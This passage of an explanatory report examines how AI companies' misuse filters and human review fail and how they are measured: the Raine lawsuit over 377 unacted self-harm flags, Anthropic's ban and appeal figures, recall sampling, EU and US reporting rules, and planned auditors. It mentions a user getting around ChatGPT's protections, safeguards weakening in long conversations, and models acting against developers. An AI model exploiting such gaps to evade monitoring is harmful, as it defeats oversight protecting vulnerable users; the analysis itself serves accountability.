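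### Raine v. OpenAI: hundreds of alleged flags

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in California that August, alleging that its software had repeatedly detected the danger and the company had failed to act. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but the conversations continued and nobody alerted his parents.

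OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the lawsuit that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he began using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's protections. However, in a post on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

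The parents' count of 377 flags and OpenAI's count of 100 suggestions to seek help could both be accurate. If so, the service repeatedly detected the danger but kept responding in much the same way, although this clearly wasn't working. It would have lacked a rule that repeated flags on one account trigger a stronger response.

One message flagged with 55% confidence is weak evidence, because it could be a song lyric or part of a school essay. Twenty-three messages flagged with more than 90% confidence are much stronger evidence, even if a few of the flags are wrong, but a service that judges each message separately can't use that difference.

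A stronger response needn't involve the police. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and a parent or friend is often better placed to help. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, in 2026, Trusted Contact, which can alert someone an adult user has chosen. Both work only if someone has set them up before the crisis.

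### What can a few cases prove?

A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that something never happens. After Anthropic's gap, it would be unwise to assume that a company's good filter covers all of its traffic. Cases can also show how a failure happens, which a test score can't, and this often suggests a fix. For example, a company could send its own support team a realistic report of psychological harm and see where it ends up.

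These cases can't show how often failures happen. Under the strict rule in the invented example, the reviewers decide not to refer 9,950 accounts, and three of those users go on to attack someone. Those three cases would make the news, but the 9,947 correct decisions would not, and neither would an attack that a referral had prevented. A company whose referrals had stopped two attacks could therefore have the same public record as one whose referrals had stopped none.

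How a case becomes public also matters when comparing companies. The decision about the Tumbler Ridge account became public after a mass killing, when people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper. Brooks shared his own transcripts, and Raine's parents went to court. Anthropic disclosed its own failure, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by their known failures would penalise Anthropic for its openness and favour a company that had never looked for failures in its own service.

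All of these cases come from services or platforms that OpenAI and Anthropic ran themselves. None involves a customer's product on Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's cloud, so they provide little evidence about the hardware chain's assistant. The lack of known cases on those clouds isn't very reassuring, because some failures would be harder to investigate afterwards. Anthropic could search eleven months of exchanges because it still had them. A cloud provider that deletes its logs after 30 days, or never keeps any, might discover that a filter had been off for a year and be unable to find out what people had done during that time.

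## What do the published figures show, and who can check them?

AI companies publish many figures about the misuse they caught and very few about what they missed. For example, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That figure shows the scale of its enforcement, but not how many harmful users it missed or how many innocent users it banned. Regulators, researchers and auditors are gaining some rights to investigate further, but as of early December 2026 the most important access is still weeks away.

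### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives enforcement totals for each half-year, and the January edition covers the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
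| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 10.6% would be the share of all bans that were wrong only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, and they probably aren't. Someone who has done nothing wrong has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer with many accounts may just open more.

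The 0.37% is probably too low, because every ban that nobody appealed is counted as correct. Some wrongly banned people won't have appealed, perhaps because they had tried Claude once and didn't much care. For 11.4 million bans, the two percentages give either 1.2 million or 42,000 wrongful bans, and the published totals don't show which is closer to the true number. Both figures also depend on Anthropic having decided the appeals correctly. Some appeals from June may still have been awaiting a decision.

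The eightfold rise in bans is also hard to interpret. The total includes people banned for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, not only people who typed harmful prompts. A crackdown on users in unsupported countries, a wave of fake accounts or a more sensitive detection system could each add millions of bans without any change in harmful use.

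Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Anthropic's detection may have become less precise, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. A single faulty rule could also explain the increase. If it had wrongly banned 30,000 people who all appealed and won, the success rate among the remaining appeals would be 3.3%, the same as in the previous half-year.

Anthropic could estimate the wrongful-ban rate without much work by having experts re-examine 1,000 bans picked at random, whether or not they were appealed. If the experts found 50 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%.

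### What the other companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and that governments made 794 requests for user data, 28 of them emergency requests. The page gives no count of bans or appeals.

Anthropic sent the same centre 15,079 reports in those six months. OpenAI's total is more than eight times as large, which could reflect more users, more uploaded images or better detection. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet on record, which hash matching can't find. A large number of matches is therefore a poor guide to how many new images get through.

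OpenAI also publishes yearly spreadsheets under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that makes online services report how they moderate content. The spreadsheets include complaints from users in the EU. Some of the figures are easy to misread without OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. For example, OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension and counts two actions on one piece of content separately.

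OpenAI's response times also need careful reading, because the figure for each broad category of harm is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory has. For example, one subcategory might have 10,000 reports with a median of one hour, while two others have five reports each with a median of 100 hours. The published figure would then be 100 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with about half of all reports within an hour.

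Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 1,817 appeals about image and video creation in the first half of 2026. It doesn't give the number of suspensions or successful appeals, so readers can't calculate the same percentages as they can from Anthropic's figures. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, over-blocking and under-blocking for Bing's filters, but doesn't publish the values. It also argues that filtering prompts mostly isn't "content moderation" as the law defines it, because Bing doesn't host what users type.

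The Bing report wouldn't help the hardware chain anyway, since it covers Microsoft's own search and image tools, not the models Microsoft hosts for customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 100 red-team operations. These figures, like the report's security submissions, measure activity rather than accuracy.

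Google published an EU report for the first half of 2025 that covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes an EU report each year, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) links to the latest edition. The law doesn't require AWS to break its figures down by AI model, though a Bedrock customer would need that breakdown.

### The missing figures

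Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline pages and Microsoft's Bing report don't include recall. They also omit the share of flags that a person reviewed, so "human review" could mean every flag or one in a thousand. Nor do they include how often reviewers agree, so an outsider can't tell whether a second reviewer would have made the same decision.

The published figures also leave out the time from flag to decision. This matters because a correct decision may be useless if it arrives after four months. Case studies give only hints of how long the process takes. In one case from Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to target more victims. Anthropic warns that it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical, so readers can't use them to calculate an average time.

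Anthropic also does not break down successful appeals by type of harm. An overall success rate of 10.6% could combine a rate of 2% for fraud with one of 40% for self-harm, and those would need very different fixes.

EU law already requires companies to report some of this. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of each automatic system, the number of complaints that led a company to reverse its decision, and the median time taken to decide complaints. Companies can choose whether to report how accurate their human reviewers are.

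The first results from social media suggest that filling in the fields of a transparency report isn't enough. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines reports from the eight largest platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Reported accuracy | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
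| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

A system can have high accuracy and very low recall, but YouTube's systems are unlikely to miss 99.85% of the material they look for. YouTube probably measured recall differently from the other platforms. Instagram and Facebook share their moderation rules and staff, as Trujillo and colleagues point out, yet their figures are 21 points apart.

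The platforms also broke the reporting rules. Three split their accuracy figures by country, although the law asks for a split by language. Some gave conflicting counts of the same thing. Snapchat, for example, reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but sent only 0.7 million to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Outsiders could spot this because the law makes platforms report through two channels. They have no second figure to compare when a company publishes only a single total on its own page.

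X would rank first on these recall figures, but such a ranking, like one based on known failures, could favour companies that barely look for what they missed.

### Measuring recall by reading what the filter passed

To measure recall properly, a company has to find out how many harmful chats its filter missed. The imaginary service from the caseload example has 10 million chats a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter flags 900 of the harmful ones. The company knows about those 900 because reviewers confirmed them, but it doesn't know that the other 100 are among the nearly 10 million unflagged chats.

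Suppose staff read a random sample of 20,000 unflagged chats, which takes 1,000 hours at three minutes each. A sample of that size contains 0.2 harmful chats on average, so there is an 82% chance that the staff find none.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows what a clean sample is worth. If a share *p* of the unflagged chats is harmful, the chance of drawing *n* harmless ones in a row is:

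(1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 20,000 chats, 3/*n* is 0.015%, so the company can be 95% confident that the filter missed no more than about 1,500 harmful chats out of the 10 million. Recall is then at least 900/(900 + 1,500), or about 38%. The audit can't show that recall is actually 90%.

A company could truthfully announce that it had checked 20,000 chats and found no harm that its filter had missed. Even a filter that missed 600 of the 1,000 harmful chats would have a 30% chance of passing that check.

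A sample of a million chats would give a much better estimate of recall. It would contain about ten missed cases, and the company could conclude that recall was probably between 83% and 95%. Reading the sample would take 50,000 hours. Even spread over 50 days, the work would require about 167 people on duty, more than three times as many as it takes to read the better filter's flags in the caseload example.

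Reviewers' mistakes become a serious problem at this scale. If they wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless chats as harmful, they will report about 1,000 false misses in the sample alongside the ten real ones. If the company counted them all as real, it would estimate the filter's recall at about 8%. Experts would have to check every apparent miss before the company used the estimate.

Having strangers read the million chats would also intrude on users' privacy. All but about ten of the chats would be harmless, and some would be about illnesses, marriages or money. The reviewers would read roughly 100,000 harmless conversations for each missed case they found.

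A targeted sample finds more harmful chats while exposing fewer people, but it can't prove that a filter misses only a few. Suppose a second AI model picks out the 100,000 most suspicious unflagged chats, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful chats that the filter missed. Staff who read 20,000 of them at random would find about 16 harmful chats, or one for every 1,250 they read. That result can show that the filter misses a lot, but it doesn't measure the misses in the other 9.9 million chats. Even if staff read a random 20,000 of those and found nothing harmful, there could still be nearly 1,500 misses among them.

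Less intrusive methods each have a drawback. An AI model could read the random sample and pass only doubtful chats to people, but it may miss the same things as the filter. Planted test prompts don't expose users' chats, but they measure recall only on the kinds of prompt that somebody thought to write. A company could ask users to volunteer their chats, but people planning a crime are unlikely to agree. If a customer has zero data retention, the company has no stored chats from that customer to sample.

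### What EU regulators and researchers will be able to see

ChatGPT will soon face closer outside scrutiny than any other chatbot in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May.

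*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Researchers vetted by the authorities will be able to request internal data to study those risks and how well OpenAI handles them. Other researchers will have a right only to data that is already public, which won't include private chats.

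The designation, however, is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Much of what people do with ChatGPT doesn't involve searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't decided. If it decides that the chat function isn't a related system, auditors might examine how ChatGPT picks news sources without ever looking at a conversation like Allan Brooks's. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the Commission can investigate related systems, working with Ireland's media regulator.

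Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and Anthropic notes that the EU's template doesn't always suit a service like this. The complaint is fair, because the EU designed the template largely for services where people post things for others to see. A completed template may therefore reveal little about private prompts.

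Outsiders can test some parts of a service without anyone's permission. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful answers through OpenAI's EU reporting form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which didn't identify the report it was answering. All 20 reports came from one account in one day, and OpenAI might have acted on some without replying. But the test was easy to run, and it checked a part of the service that OpenAI's published totals don't describe well.

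### Incident reports

Two laws make developers report serious incidents, but neither is meant to cover ordinary mistakes by filters or reviewers. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that fail to report. A death can count as a serious incident even if an AI system led to it only indirectly.

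California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Harm from a user's misuse generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

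An attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, with eight victims, would probably fall below California's threshold. Whether the EU rule applied would depend largely on whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths. Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters on its feedback platforms would probably fall outside both laws, because there is no sign that anyone was harmed. Both laws largely leave out near misses, which teach aviation regulators a great deal.

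The public won't see most of what companies report. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

The Trump administration's AI task force also told AI companies in October to report incidents of "rogue behaviour" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The phrase seems to refer more to models acting against their developers' wishes than to users asking for harmful things.

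### Government testers

Government institutes can examine a model and its safeguards more closely than outside researchers can, as the UK and US testers did with Anthropic's filters. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

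This kind of testing can show how hard it is to break a safeguard, but it isn't designed to count unread flags or mistaken bans, because testers would need the company's live records to do that.

The public may not learn the results either. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House said in August it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, added that only a select group of companies would know the details. The test questions need to stay out of training data, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what the tests cover or what counts as passing.

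### The auditors due by the end of December

Outside auditors could in principle see everything the other groups can't. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promise grew out of an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

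Nothing in the accord is binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting the news site Semafor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies will choose and pay their auditors. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but those auditors have detailed legal standards to apply and can face lawsuits if they ignore them. Here the standards for internal controls aren't due until January, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

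Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six. An auditor at OpenAI might examine how the company trained the model behind the hardware chain's assistant, but Microsoft runs the filter and the abuse monitoring, and Microsoft has made no such promise under the accord.

If the six companies give their auditors enough access, the auditors could solve much of the privacy problem in measuring recall. A small team bound by confidentiality could draw the random sample, have experts check the apparent misses and publish only the result, with its margin of error. The team could re-examine a random set of bans in the same way. Neither task appears in the public announcements so far.
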